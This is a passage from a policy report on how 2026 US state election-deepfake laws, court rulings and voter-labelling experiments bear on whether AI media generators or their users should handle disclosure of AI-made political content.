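The First Amendment restricts governments, so Midjourney can ban campaign images, and OpenAI can draw ballot-stuffing as a cartoon, without meeting strict scrutiny. Neither Mendez nor Park ruled on a company's own decision to refuse or label political media. In his ruling on AB 2655, as quoted in X's brief, Mendez described Section 230 as a way to promote "self-regulation and self-moderation" free from the threat of lawsuits.

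Supporters of leaving disclosure to the user can still use the judges' reasoning. If a compulsory notice ruins a parody, it does so whether a legislature or a software company wrote it. But the judges also preferred private responses to misleading posts, such as Community Notes added by other people, over government ones. A label that a company voluntarily builds into its generator is also a private response, but it appears inside the satirist's own work, like the disclaimers that Mendez and Park rejected.

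The rulings weaken one argument for stricter generators, which is that they help uphold disclosure law. A provider that refused to make unlabelled satire in Hawaii this autumn to uphold Act 191 would have been enforcing a law that the state could no longer enforce. To justify the refusal, it would need another reason, such as the harm the picture might do.

### The challenges to Minnesota's ban

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with the state legislator Mary Franson. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against both in February 2026 without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. Franson lost because she had waited too long to sue. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the ban didn't apply to Kohls because it covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would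 believe it, and he had labelled his video as parody.

Minnesota is usually listed among the states where a label is no defence, but on this reading a parody label puts a video outside the ban. States United, which represented the state in the appeal, likewise says in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the trial judge found that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content such as parody.

The same case shows a weakness in relying on the user. Kohls disclosed that he had edited or generated the video's sounds and pictures. Elon Musk then shared the video on X without conveying that it was a parody or that AI had made it, and Franson shared Musk's post. The court thought Franson's unlabelled post was arguably illegal. Many viewers therefore saw the video without a disclosure, even though Kohls had made one. A notice inside the picture would have been more likely to remain visible when Musk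 shared the video.

The question of whether counter-speech would be enough also came up in Minnesota, where the state submitted two expert declarations saying it would not. One expert cited a nonexistent article that he or she had got from ChatGPT, and the judge struck out that declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. In March, the plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

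X's separate challenge has not yet reached the constitutional question. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino found that X had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that users who spread deepfakes may face charges under the statute, but the platform may not. X amended its complaint, and in September the state's attorney general argued that it still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360. The maker of a video model is even less involved in spreading the finished clip than X is.

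### How often campaigns disclosed AI in 2026

If users reliably disclosed, providers would have little reason to intervene. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which had found 33 AI advertisements by May and 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Sixty-nine percent of the 164 had no AI disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by 11 October the project had counted 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending, with over 70 percent undisclosed. In the 2024 campaigns, it had detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI advertisements. Neither the September nor the October count includes the last three weeks before the vote.

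The undisclosed advertisements also cost more on average. In September they made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending, or roughly $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for those with a disclaimer. Campaigns that spend this much can usually afford a lawyer, so ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain most of the missing disclaimers.

These figures still don't measure how often advertisers broke the law. Many of the advertisements didn't legally need a notice, because the state had no disclosure law, the election was too far away, or the statute left out federal candidates. Others used AI for something no deepfake statute covers, such as Rogelberg's example of a generated handshake in place of stock footage. To calculate a rate of lawbreaking, researchers would have to determine where and when each advertisement ran, whom it showed and how realistic it was, and then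 count only those that needed a label, which the September report doesn't do.

The list is also not a random sample. The researchers followed news reports, searched for advertisements with AI disclaimers, and watched for AI visuals in their own tracking. Searching for disclaimers favors advertisements that disclose their use of AI, and a convincing fake without a disclaimer may never reach the list, so disclosure probably looks more common than it was. News coverage also skews the sample because journalists are more likely to write about an outrageous deepfake than about a generated image of a waiting room.

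A missing disclaimer doesn't by itself show that a user ignored the law, since a campaign with no duty to disclose may have decided not to. Later experiments on how voters treat candidates who disclose help explain why a campaign might make that choice.

### Complaints and their outcomes

In 2026, candidates depicted in deepfakes did much of the policing themselves. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes several disputes from August and September.

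In Texas, the state representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, after his campaign ran AI-generated advertisements that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The Texas ban applies for 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that the period should be counted back from the start of early voting. She got the campaign to remove the advertisements, although a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". Walker reports no ruling on the dates.

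A threat had less effect in Wisconsin. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress, sent a cease-and-desist letter to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, over videos that attributed invented statements to her. He replied with an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist". Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee over his AI advertisements, but North Carolina has no law against using AI in campaign advertisements, so in practice the matter was left entirely to Lee.

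In September, Judge Susan Watters sided, on First Amendment grounds, with a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new law on election deepfakes, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Bruce Blakeman's advertisements in New York also drew a complaint. In late September, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that disclosure was still lacking despite state laws.

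A month before the vote, Walker reported no fine or conviction in any of the disputes she described. That is a short time to judge laws that rely on lawsuits and prosecutions, and some campaigns may have added labels because they feared a complaint. But a remedy that arrives after election day doesn't help the voters who saw the clip. It also depends on the victim noticing the clip and hiring a lawyer, which a candidate for county office may not be able to afford.

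### Reminders and attestations

A provider that leaves disclosure to the user can still tell the user that it may be required. When someone downloads a realistic picture of a politician, the provider could display a sentence saying that many states require a notice on AI-generated election media, with a link to the rules. The main providers' usage policies don't name any of these laws, so many people wouldn't otherwise know about them. As a precedent, AB 502 exempts broadcasters from liability for a paid advertisement if they have given the buyer the state's rules.

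A reminder does little harm when it goes to the wrong person. In the earlier invented example, a filter that caught 9,000 covered requests also refused 49,500 others. If the provider showed a reminder instead, those 49,500 users would lose a few seconds but still get their pictures. A filter for candidates' names would miss the waiting-room picture, but the provider could cover it by showing the reminder to everyone who makes realistic images in the months before an election. People would soon stop reading the reminder, though, if it appeared every time they made something unrelated, such as a birthday card.

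It would help the volunteer with the flyer most but do little about Van Orden, who kept posting AI videos after a lawyer's letter.

A provider could go further and require an attestation. Before downloading the hospital clip, the consultant would have to tick a box confirming that the campaign will add any notice the law requires. A dishonest consultant could tick it too, but the provider would then have a record, and a false statement would give it a simple reason to close the account. The record might also help a prosecutor in a state that punishes people who should have known better. It would help less under AB 502, since a broken promise to add a notice doesn't prove malice about the content itself.

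Attestations create problems for both users and providers. A satirist may not want a company to keep a list of the political jokes she has declared, especially if a subpoena could reach it. If a user tells the provider that a realistic clip of an opponent is for an attack advertisement in Maryland, where such clips are illegal even with a label, the provider can no longer claim ignorance, and delivering the clip begins to look reckless. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to ask. Providers could reduce both problems by asking for a general promise once, when a campaign or advertising agency opens a business account, and showing everyone else only the reminder.

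## Can a generator know what the law requires of a request?

On 11 March 2026 the NRSC, the Republican Party's campaign committee for US Senate races, released an online advertisement against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas. In it, a lifelike AI-generated Talarico reads aloud his old posts on race, religion and transgender issues. The posts are real, but Talarico never filmed the reading, and between posts the figure adds remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh, I love this one too!" Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico ever made these remarks. The 85-second advertisement shows the words "AI GENERATED" almost throughout, mostly in small, faint type in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label the first time he watched.

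Texas law did not require even that label. The state's deepfake ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, and Common Dreams reports that it covers only state races, which would exclude US Senate races. A bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Some other states would have required a notice on a clip like this the day it came out.

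A current AI model can look up and read the relevant statutes in moments. Determining what they require is harder for a provider, because that depends on facts about the advertisement, many of which the provider doesn't have.

### The facts that decide whether a duty applies

Suppose the committee's editor had uploaded a photograph of Talarico to a hosted video model and pasted in the script. The provider would know the clip's origin, language and length, and whether the model generated the sound as well as the pictures. It could probably recognise Talarico, but it might not recognise a candidate for county office.

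Realism is harder to judge, even from the finished file. In May, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* with AI imitations of the voices of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. In City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), the election lawyer Sarah Steiner argues that an average viewer could reasonably take the voices for genuine recordings. A filter that checked only the pictures would have passed the video as an obvious cartoon.

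Only the user can supply other facts, such as who will pay for the clip, which election it concerns, roughly when it will run and whether the person depicted has agreed. The Utah Code's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) covers only communications paid for by campaign committees, political committees, parties, or people spending political contributions. The NRSC would probably count as part of a party, but a supporter who spent his own money on the same clip would probably not have to include a notice. Minnesota bans certain deepfakes only if the person shown has not agreed to their distribution, while Colorado's disclosure law has no exception for consent.

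Users know their own intentions but have little reason to admit bad ones. Texas punishes only deepfakes made with intent to deceive. R Street's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) describes a Nebraska bill that required an intent to injure someone's reputation and a Connecticut bill that required an intent to influence the election. A consultant would readily say that an attack ad is meant to influence an election, but hardly anyone would admit that it is meant to deceive.

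Whether something is satire is partly a matter of opinion. Blakeman's campaign said its cartoon was satire and needed no disclaimer, then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post but not to the video. Steiner replied that calling something parody doesn't settle the question. No court had yet applied the New York provision, so neither the campaign nor a provider could have looked up the answer.

Providers face a similar problem in judging truth, because the need for a label often depends on how false or deceptive the content is, as R Street points out. To separate Talarico's posts from the added remarks, a provider would have to check every line of the script against his accounts. Software could find the posts, but a line missing from his accounts might still come from a speech that nobody put online. The user's description might not help either. The NRSC said it had used AI to show Talarico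 "reading his own words", although its own transcript includes the added remarks.

Some facts relevant to the law don't exist yet when the model makes the clip. The campaign may not have chosen a release date, and an editor may later add captions or replace the voice. A picture made for a website may end up on a flyer, which could matter in Utah, where a bill would extend the state's rule to printed advertisements (Utah Legislature, 2026). The law can change too. California's AB 502 took effect on 19 September, so a consultant who finished a clip in August for use in October could not have checked it against the final rules. *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (New York State Assembly, 2026), introduced in July, would replace New York's disclosure duty with a ban. If it passed, a correctly labelled clip could become illegal to distribute.

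### The same clip in four states

Talarico is on the ballot only in Texas, and showing his clip elsewhere would not necessarily bring it under another state's law. Colorado's rule, for example, applies only if the audience includes people who can vote for the office the candidate is seeking. In a fair comparison, a party committee would make the same clip four times, each time replacing Talarico with a candidate for governor of a different state (Oregon, Colorado, New York or Minnesota), and release all four on 11 March.

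*Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (Wangen, 2024), a memorandum for Wyoming legislators, reprints the Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota statutes as they stood in mid-2024. The New York wording comes from *Political communication*, the New York State Senate's online text of the law.

| State | What the statute demands | Would it apply on 11 March? | What the generator doesn't know |
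|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | A statement that the video has been manipulated, with no set size or duration | Yes, there is no time limit | Whether the clip will support or oppose a candidate; whether it is satire |
| Colorado | A fixed 18-word sentence in letters at least as large as any other text; metadata with the sentence, the tool, and the date and time of creation | No, both the primary and the general election were too far away | The release date; the audience; the size of later captions; whether it is satire |
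| New York | "This video has been manipulated", in letters no smaller than other text; a separate "Paid for by" line for political committees | Yes, there is no time limit | The sponsor; the size of later captions; what the publisher knows; whether it is satire |
| Minnesota | No distribution without consent if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the election; the text makes no exception for labels | Only if a party's nominating convention fell by 9 June, or absentee voting for a primary or special election had begun | Consent; intent; the convention date; the start of absentee voting |

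The NRSC's "AI GENERATED" label might have been enough in Oregon, which prescribes no exact words. In New York it would have failed at any size because the wording is wrong. Colorado would have required nothing in March, but rerunning the same file in October would have required the long sentence and the metadata. By then absentee voting would also have begun in Minnesota, and the ban would have applied. A prominent label might still help there, as Christopher Kohls's parody label did, but one that a forensics expert overlooked probably would not.

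Some legislatures seem to have accepted that the toolmaker can't know what the law requires of each request. Colorado's law exempts companies that only supply the technology behind a deepfake. Utah's law and one of Arizona's two deepfake laws define "creator" to exclude anyone who only provides the technology. Under these laws, a provider that tries to work out the rules for its users does so voluntarily.

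### Asking the user

When someone requests realistic media of a politician, a provider could show a short form that asks who will pay for it, which election it concerns and when it will run. If a New York campaign answered honestly, the provider could supply the exact disclosure sentence the state requires. With the same form, the NRSC would have learned that Texas required no disclosure in March.

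The form costs little to build, but a user can lie on it as easily as on an attestation. Honest answers may also be wrong by the time the advertisement runs, because agencies often prepare several versions before a client chooses one. A teacher or reporter would have to tell a software company about a political project that no disclosure law covers. If the provider deletes the answers to protect people's privacy, it loses its evidence against users who lied.

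Many people use a generator through another company's product, such as a design app that sends their requests to the model. The model's provider has no direct contact with these people, so it can't show them a form. It can require the app's developer by contract to ask the questions and pass on the answers, but that adds work for small developers, and the provider would struggle to check whether a person saw the questions.

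Even a truthful user may be asking for only a few seconds of a longer advertisement, and the provider may never see the rest. *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) quotes Vinny Minchillo, a Republican ad maker who has used AI for a transition between two shots and to animate a still image. The Texas Tribune reports that an advertisement for Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Democratic primary for the same Senate seat, closes with a picture of her in a huge crowd that Google's Gemini identified as made with Google's AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes a Maryland advertisement with a brief AI-generated shot of men in suits throwing golden basketballs.

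An editor could have built the Talarico clip the same way, using one request for a clip of him reading a post he really wrote and another for a clip of him saying "So true, so true". The second clip is almost meaningless by itself. Talarico appears to praise his own post about "radicalized white men" only after the editor joins the two clips, so a provider that checked each request separately could miss the invented endorsement.

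### Verified accounts and location data

A provider could offer verified accounts to political advertisers. A campaign would prove that it is registered with the election authorities and name its race, and the provider would attach the right notice to its output. This would identify the likely publisher, payer and election in one step, and a registration is harder to fake than an answer on a form. Verified accounts would suit the NRSC, a national committee that already announces its advertisements under its own name.

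It would work less well for everyone else who makes political media. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six advertisements with AI-generated content mocking Talarico over several days in June, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Because the group isn't a candidate's campaign, the provider would also need a rule for outside groups. Advertising agencies work for clients in many states and would have to name the client for each job. A county candidate with no staff might use a personal account to avoid the paperwork.

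People who want to deceive voters would also use ordinary accounts, so the provider must still decide what those accounts may do. Barring them from depicting politicians would force satirists and reporters to register or go elsewhere, while allowing it would give a dishonest campaign no reason to verify itself. Verification therefore mainly helps campaigns that already want to comply. It is still useful to them because missing a caption rule can expose them to a lawsuit.

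The privacy risk is unusually high because the provider would hold a list of campaigns together with their unreleased attack ads, which opponents and hackers would want to see. The provider would need to limit which employees could open those files and delete unused drafts quickly. Midjourney would also have to drop its ban on campaign images before it could offer such accounts.

A provider can usually estimate a user's location from an internet address without the user having to do anything. However, disclosure laws depend on which voters the advertisement is meant for, not where its editor is. The NRSC announced its Texas advertisement from Washington, D.C. An internet address there would not have shown the provider any connection to Texas, and neither would more precise location data from the editor's phone.

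Location works best for a volunteer who designs a flyer at home for a local race. The provider could use it to suggest that state's rules, as long as the volunteer can correct the guess. But a virtual private network can hide the user's location, and a request sent through another company's app may show only the address of a data centre. Storing locations with political prompts would also create a sensitive record of people's opinions, to support a guess that is often wrong.

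### One label written to the strictest rule

A provider could instead put one label on everything, written to satisfy the strictest state, without trying to identify which law applies. This is straightforward for some requirements. A notice that stays on screen throughout also satisfies a state that requires less, and including the metadata Colorado requires causes no problem in Oregon. For audio longer than two minutes, a provider could follow Colorado and repeat the notice at least once a minute, which also satisfies New York's two-minute interval.

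The difficulty is the wording, because the required sentences differ and none includes the others. New York requires "This video has been manipulated". Utah requires "This content generated by AI" when both pictures and sound are synthetic. Colorado requires a statement that the video has been edited and that its content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". These three notices total 28 words, and the sentence that California's AB 2355 requires from political committees brings the total to 36. On a phone, 36 words in the advertisement's largest lettering would leave little room for the picture.

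The label could still fail to meet the law. If the editor later adds a larger headline, the notice becomes too small for Colorado and New York. If the editor replaces the synthetic voice with an actor's, Utah requires a different sentence, "This video content generated by AI". No label would make the clip clearly lawful in Minnesota. Satirists would have to include a notice that most statutes don't require of them, in lettering as large as what troubled the judges in California and Hawaii.

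A shorter label, "This video has been manipulated", would do more good. Shown in easily readable type throughout the clip, it meets Oregon's rule and gives the publisher a defence under Idaho's, which Wangen also reprints. It also meets New York's rule if no other text is larger, and it matches the sentence in AB 502, although California also specifies the font and minimum size. A provider that wants one default label for realistic videos of politicians should probably choose this wording over the more common "AI-generated". Several legislatures have chosen "manipulated", although it is an odd description of a video with no original.

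### How much of the work a generator can do

A generator can meet most of the requirements for hidden marks by itself. It can write all three items that Colorado requires into the metadata, though editing software has to preserve them. Utah also requires a tamper-evident record of everyone who later modified the content. The generator can start that record, but any program later used to edit the content has to add to it.

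A generator can add a legible visible label by default, which meets the simplest laws if the editor leaves it in place. Size rules like Colorado's and New York's have to be checked against the finished advertisement. Editing software could compare the label's size with that of the other captions when the user exports the video, so a company such as Adobe, which sells both a generator and editing programs, is better placed to help than one that offers only a model.

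Utah's law shows that legislators can write disclosure rules that let a generator do more of the compliance. The law applies only to communications intended to influence a vote, but it has no test of realism, deception or satire, and no time limit. The notice has to appear only during the parts that contain synthetic media, so a generator could put it in each shot, and it would stay in the right place if an editor later added real footage. A later change of soundtrack could make the wording wrong, but the provider would need to know far less than under Colorado's law. However, the rule also covers harmless material, such as an AI-generated picture of a waiting room or an obvious cartoon, if a campaign pays for it to win votes.

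Only the publisher can confirm who paid for the clip and decide when to run it and which voters to show it to. In Minnesota the publisher must also decide whether to run it at all, unless the provider refuses to make it. But knowing the facts doesn't ensure that a publisher complies. Another Blakeman advertisement shows AI-generated versions of Hochul and Mamdani walking through a park. Goldin reports that it names its sponsor throughout but never mentions AI, despite New York's disclosure law. The campaign knew who was paying, which voters it wanted to reach and how it had made the pictures.

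## What AI labels do to the people who see them

If Blakeman's campaign had put New York's notice on the park advertisement, some voters would have missed it. Others would have understood that Hochul and Mamdani never took that walk, but might still have thought less of Hochul. A few might have thought less of Blakeman for using AI. Researchers have measured each of these responses, though rarely all in one experiment, and a label can change one without changing the others. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree about whether labels work when they only measured different responses.

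### Noticing the label

Hany Farid, who studies fakes professionally, missed the label on the Talarico advertisement at first, and people in experiments miss labels too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a small banner under the picture in a social media post, and some participants said they didn't notice it at first. In a 2024 experiment at New York University (NYU), many people who watched political advertisements didn't notice the AI disclaimers, according to its leader, Scott Brennen, in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

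These participants had only one post or two advertisements to look at. People scrolling through a feed or half watching television will probably miss more labels. Some researchers avoid this problem by showing the warning alone on the screen before the video starts. Their results are closer to measuring the effect of a label that people have read, so an ordinary caption in the corner of an advertisement will usually have less effect.

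### Believing that the event happened

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments on belief, with 7,579 Americans in total. They used pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, then did an unrelated task and rated how much they believed the claim the picture seemed to prove. Every label the researchers tested lowered belief. The table gives the results for five of them.

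| Experiment | What the label told viewers | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-Generated": made using artificial intelligence | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated": altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| October 2023 | "False": reviewed by independent fact-checkers | −0.23 |
| December 2023 | Generated using AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 |
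| December 2023 | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. Drops of 0.14 and 0.27 standard deviations are small, given that every picture was fake. If the answers followed a bell curve, the smaller drop would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and the larger to about the 39th.

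The "AI-Generated" label also had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post. The other three labels in the October experiment did reduce sharing. Some people evidently would share a picture they doubt, perhaps because it is funny.

According to *It Works When It Works*, a preprint on political images, AI labels made people think that humans had been less involved in creating a picture, but didn't change how true they thought it was or whether they meant to engage with it. Wittenberg and colleagues may have found an effect on belief because they chose pictures that seemed to prove a specific false claim, so learning that AI made the picture removed the evidence for the claim. A label gives viewers much less reason to change their minds if the picture only illustrates a point, as the crowded waiting room does.

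### Warnings on deepfake videos

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the consultant's hospital clip. In two of the three, American participants watched a video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, of a fictional local official named John Carter admitting he had taken a bribe. The researchers had used software to put another actor's face on the man in the video. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

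In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, those who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, and those who read the warning gave 0.62. A control group, who watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect.

Some people who believed the warning were still influenced by the deepfake. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 75 people saw both the warning and the deepfake. Of these, 52 said the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among those who saw this deepfake, 56 percent of the people who were warned believed the confession because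 of the video, compared with 87.5 percent of those who weren't.

These results may exaggerate how much a known fake influences people. Carter is fictional, and participants had almost nothing except the video to judge him by, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. Their groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each condition of the second experiment.

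Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. The warning, shown by itself for at least five seconds, said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had never seen the video. The warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment, after setting aside the other factor the researchers varied, and 6 percent in the second.

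In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover saying that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the voiceover together only halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people prefer a doubtful culprit to none, and that dismissing the accusation would leave the story without a suspect.

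Voters may find the hospital clip easier to dismiss, because they don't need another explanation for a speech that never took place and the opponent can point to what she has actually said about the hospital. Spearing and colleagues also think warnings might work better when a deepfake contradicts the known record of a familiar person. But a candidate for county office may have no record that voters know.

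### Being persuaded anyway

Viewers who know that an event never happened can still react to it emotionally. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that someone who sees a public figure doing something bad in a synthetic advertisement "might still have negative emotions about them as a result". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a laboratory study, gives her some indirect support. Labelling a face as AI-made changed the brain signals linked to categorising and reassessing it, but not the signal linked to an emotional response. The study used faces, not attack ads, so it can't show whether a label would calm someone who was already angry.

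*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on persuasion, which used text. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on this shift, on how accurate people thought the argument was, or on whether they meant to share it. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so inattention can't explain the result.

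Other experiments on text have found that labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to humans, especially human experts. It also describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference to the persuasiveness of messages tailored to the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues described their AI as an expert, which may have given it some authority that a plain "AI-generated" notice would not.

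We can infer little about the hospital clip from their result. An argument for paying athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so a sensible reader might ignore the label, but a recording of a speech is evidence only if someone gave the speech. The result applies better to the waiting-room advertisement. If the campaign argues that the county needs more nurses, a voter can accept the argument while knowing that AI made the picture, and disclosure laws aren't meant to prevent that.

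### Judging the candidate who used AI

About a thousand people took part in the NYU experiment, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each watched two advertisements for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. The candidates were Republican, Democratic or of no clear party. Some advertisements carried the disclaimer that Michigan requires, some carried Florida's, and others had none. Participants then rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the advertisement was.

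The disclaimers lowered ratings of the candidates whose advertisements carried them. Brennen called the effects "pretty small" and thought this was partly because so many viewers had missed the labels. People marked down candidates of their own party and candidates without a party, but not necessarily candidates of the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Lower ratings from a candidate's own party could still matter to a campaign because, as Brennen points out, political advertisements rarely change which candidate people choose and are more useful for getting a candidate's own supporters to donate and vote.

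The result for attack ads surprised the researchers. Without a label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, the attacker's ratings fell significantly and the target's didn't change. Since the unlabelled ads hadn't left the target rated below the attacker, there may have been little damage for the label to undo.

The closest thing to a replication comes from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation, the trade group's research arm. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes two versions of a mock mayoral ad with the same script. One used no AI, and the other gave the candidate an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment, and their approval of the message fell sharply when the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated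 by artificial intelligence" appeared. The disclaimer made people more distrustful even of the version without AI.

Consultants have a stake in this result because they make the advertisements that would carry the disclaimers. The study also measured reactions to the message more than opinions of the candidate, so it supports the NYU finding but doesn't replicate it. It adds that people react to the notice itself as well as to artificial-looking pictures.

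Viewers don't seem to penalise AI in every kind of advertising. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four AI labels on commercial video advertisements. All four made more people aware that AI had been used, and none reduced the advertisements' performance. Viewers may hold politicians to a stricter standard than companies, or the difference may come from the labels and from how well made the advertisements were. Neither Brennen's team nor the AAPC Foundation used real candidates, and no experiment on actual 2026 campaign advertisements seems to have been published yet.

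### The reward for leaving the label off

The NYU experiment suggests that a campaign loses some goodwill among its own supporters when it labels an attack ad, and that the attack works at least as well without the label. A campaign that cares only about winning should therefore disclose only if the expected penalty, meaning the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, outweighs the expected loss of support. In 2026 the chance looked low, as Walker had found no fine or conviction in the disputes she described a month before the vote. The effects in the experiment were small, but in a close race a small loss of support may worry a campaign more than an unlikely fine.

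Campaigns' behavior is consistent with this reasoning. Most of the AI advertisements on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had no disclaimer. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. They used an AI model to flag images that looked AI-generated, then checked 505 of the flagged images on X by hand. Neither the candidates nor the platform had disclosed the use of AI in any of them. The researchers found only one statement about AI-generated content across all the campaign websites.

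Some of the 505 images probably needed no disclosure because AI had not made them. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their detector on 340 images that earlier researchers had classified, and it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not AI-generated. A similar error rate across more than 100,000 mostly ordinary campaign images would produce thousands of false positives. The complete absence of labels is still striking, but the study can't show how many campaigns had something to disclose.

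These counts also don't show why campaigns fail to disclose their use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws. Most consultants don't defend concealment. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones said it would be ethical to make an entire advertisement with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures were 68 and 56 percent. Some consultants may want everyone to disclose but not want to be the first to do so.

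A campaign could also avoid the penalty by not using AI. If disclosure laws led campaigns to do this, candidates in states with these laws should use less AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no such difference overall, although federal candidates did use slightly less under these laws. Since most of the laws cover only deceptive media, the finding is weak evidence of how campaigns treat the media that the laws cover.

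The penalty gives a campaign another reason to crop out a label the provider added, or to use a tool that doesn't add one.

### Wording

Some labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how media was made, and others, such as "could mislead people", warn that it may deceive. "Manipulated" is in between, since it describes a process but suggests bad intent. In the October experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-Generated", a statistically significant difference. But participants said they learned more from the "AI-Generated" label about how the picture was made.

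The NYU experiment found a similar trade-off. Michigan's label said the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and showed speech or conduct that did not occur. Florida's said it was "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". When Brennen's team asked which technology had produced the advertisement, people who saw Michigan's label generally chose answers such as video editing, as did people who saw no label. California's AB 502 and New York require the sentence "This video has been manipulated", which doesn't mention AI either. That sentence may make voters doubt the hospital clip more than an "AI-generated" notice would, but many of them won't learn that AI was involved.

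Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels lowered belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations, when they said both that a picture was AI-generated and that it could mislead people. This combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two messages' separate effects and, if anything, slightly smaller.

The strongest wording in these experiments is the hardest for a generator to add automatically, because the provider often can't tell whether a picture will mislead anyone. "Could mislead people" fairly describes the hospital clip but not the waiting room. Neutral wording doesn't fully solve this, because viewers draw their own conclusions. Participants told Wittenberg and colleagues that every label, including "AI-Generated", helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels also reduced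 belief in true posts.

A warning that doesn't refer to a particular video is a poor substitute for one that does. Clark and Lewandowsky asked some participants only to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". This made them more suspicious and lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make them any more likely to recognise the video as a deepfake. The researchers advise against such general warnings.

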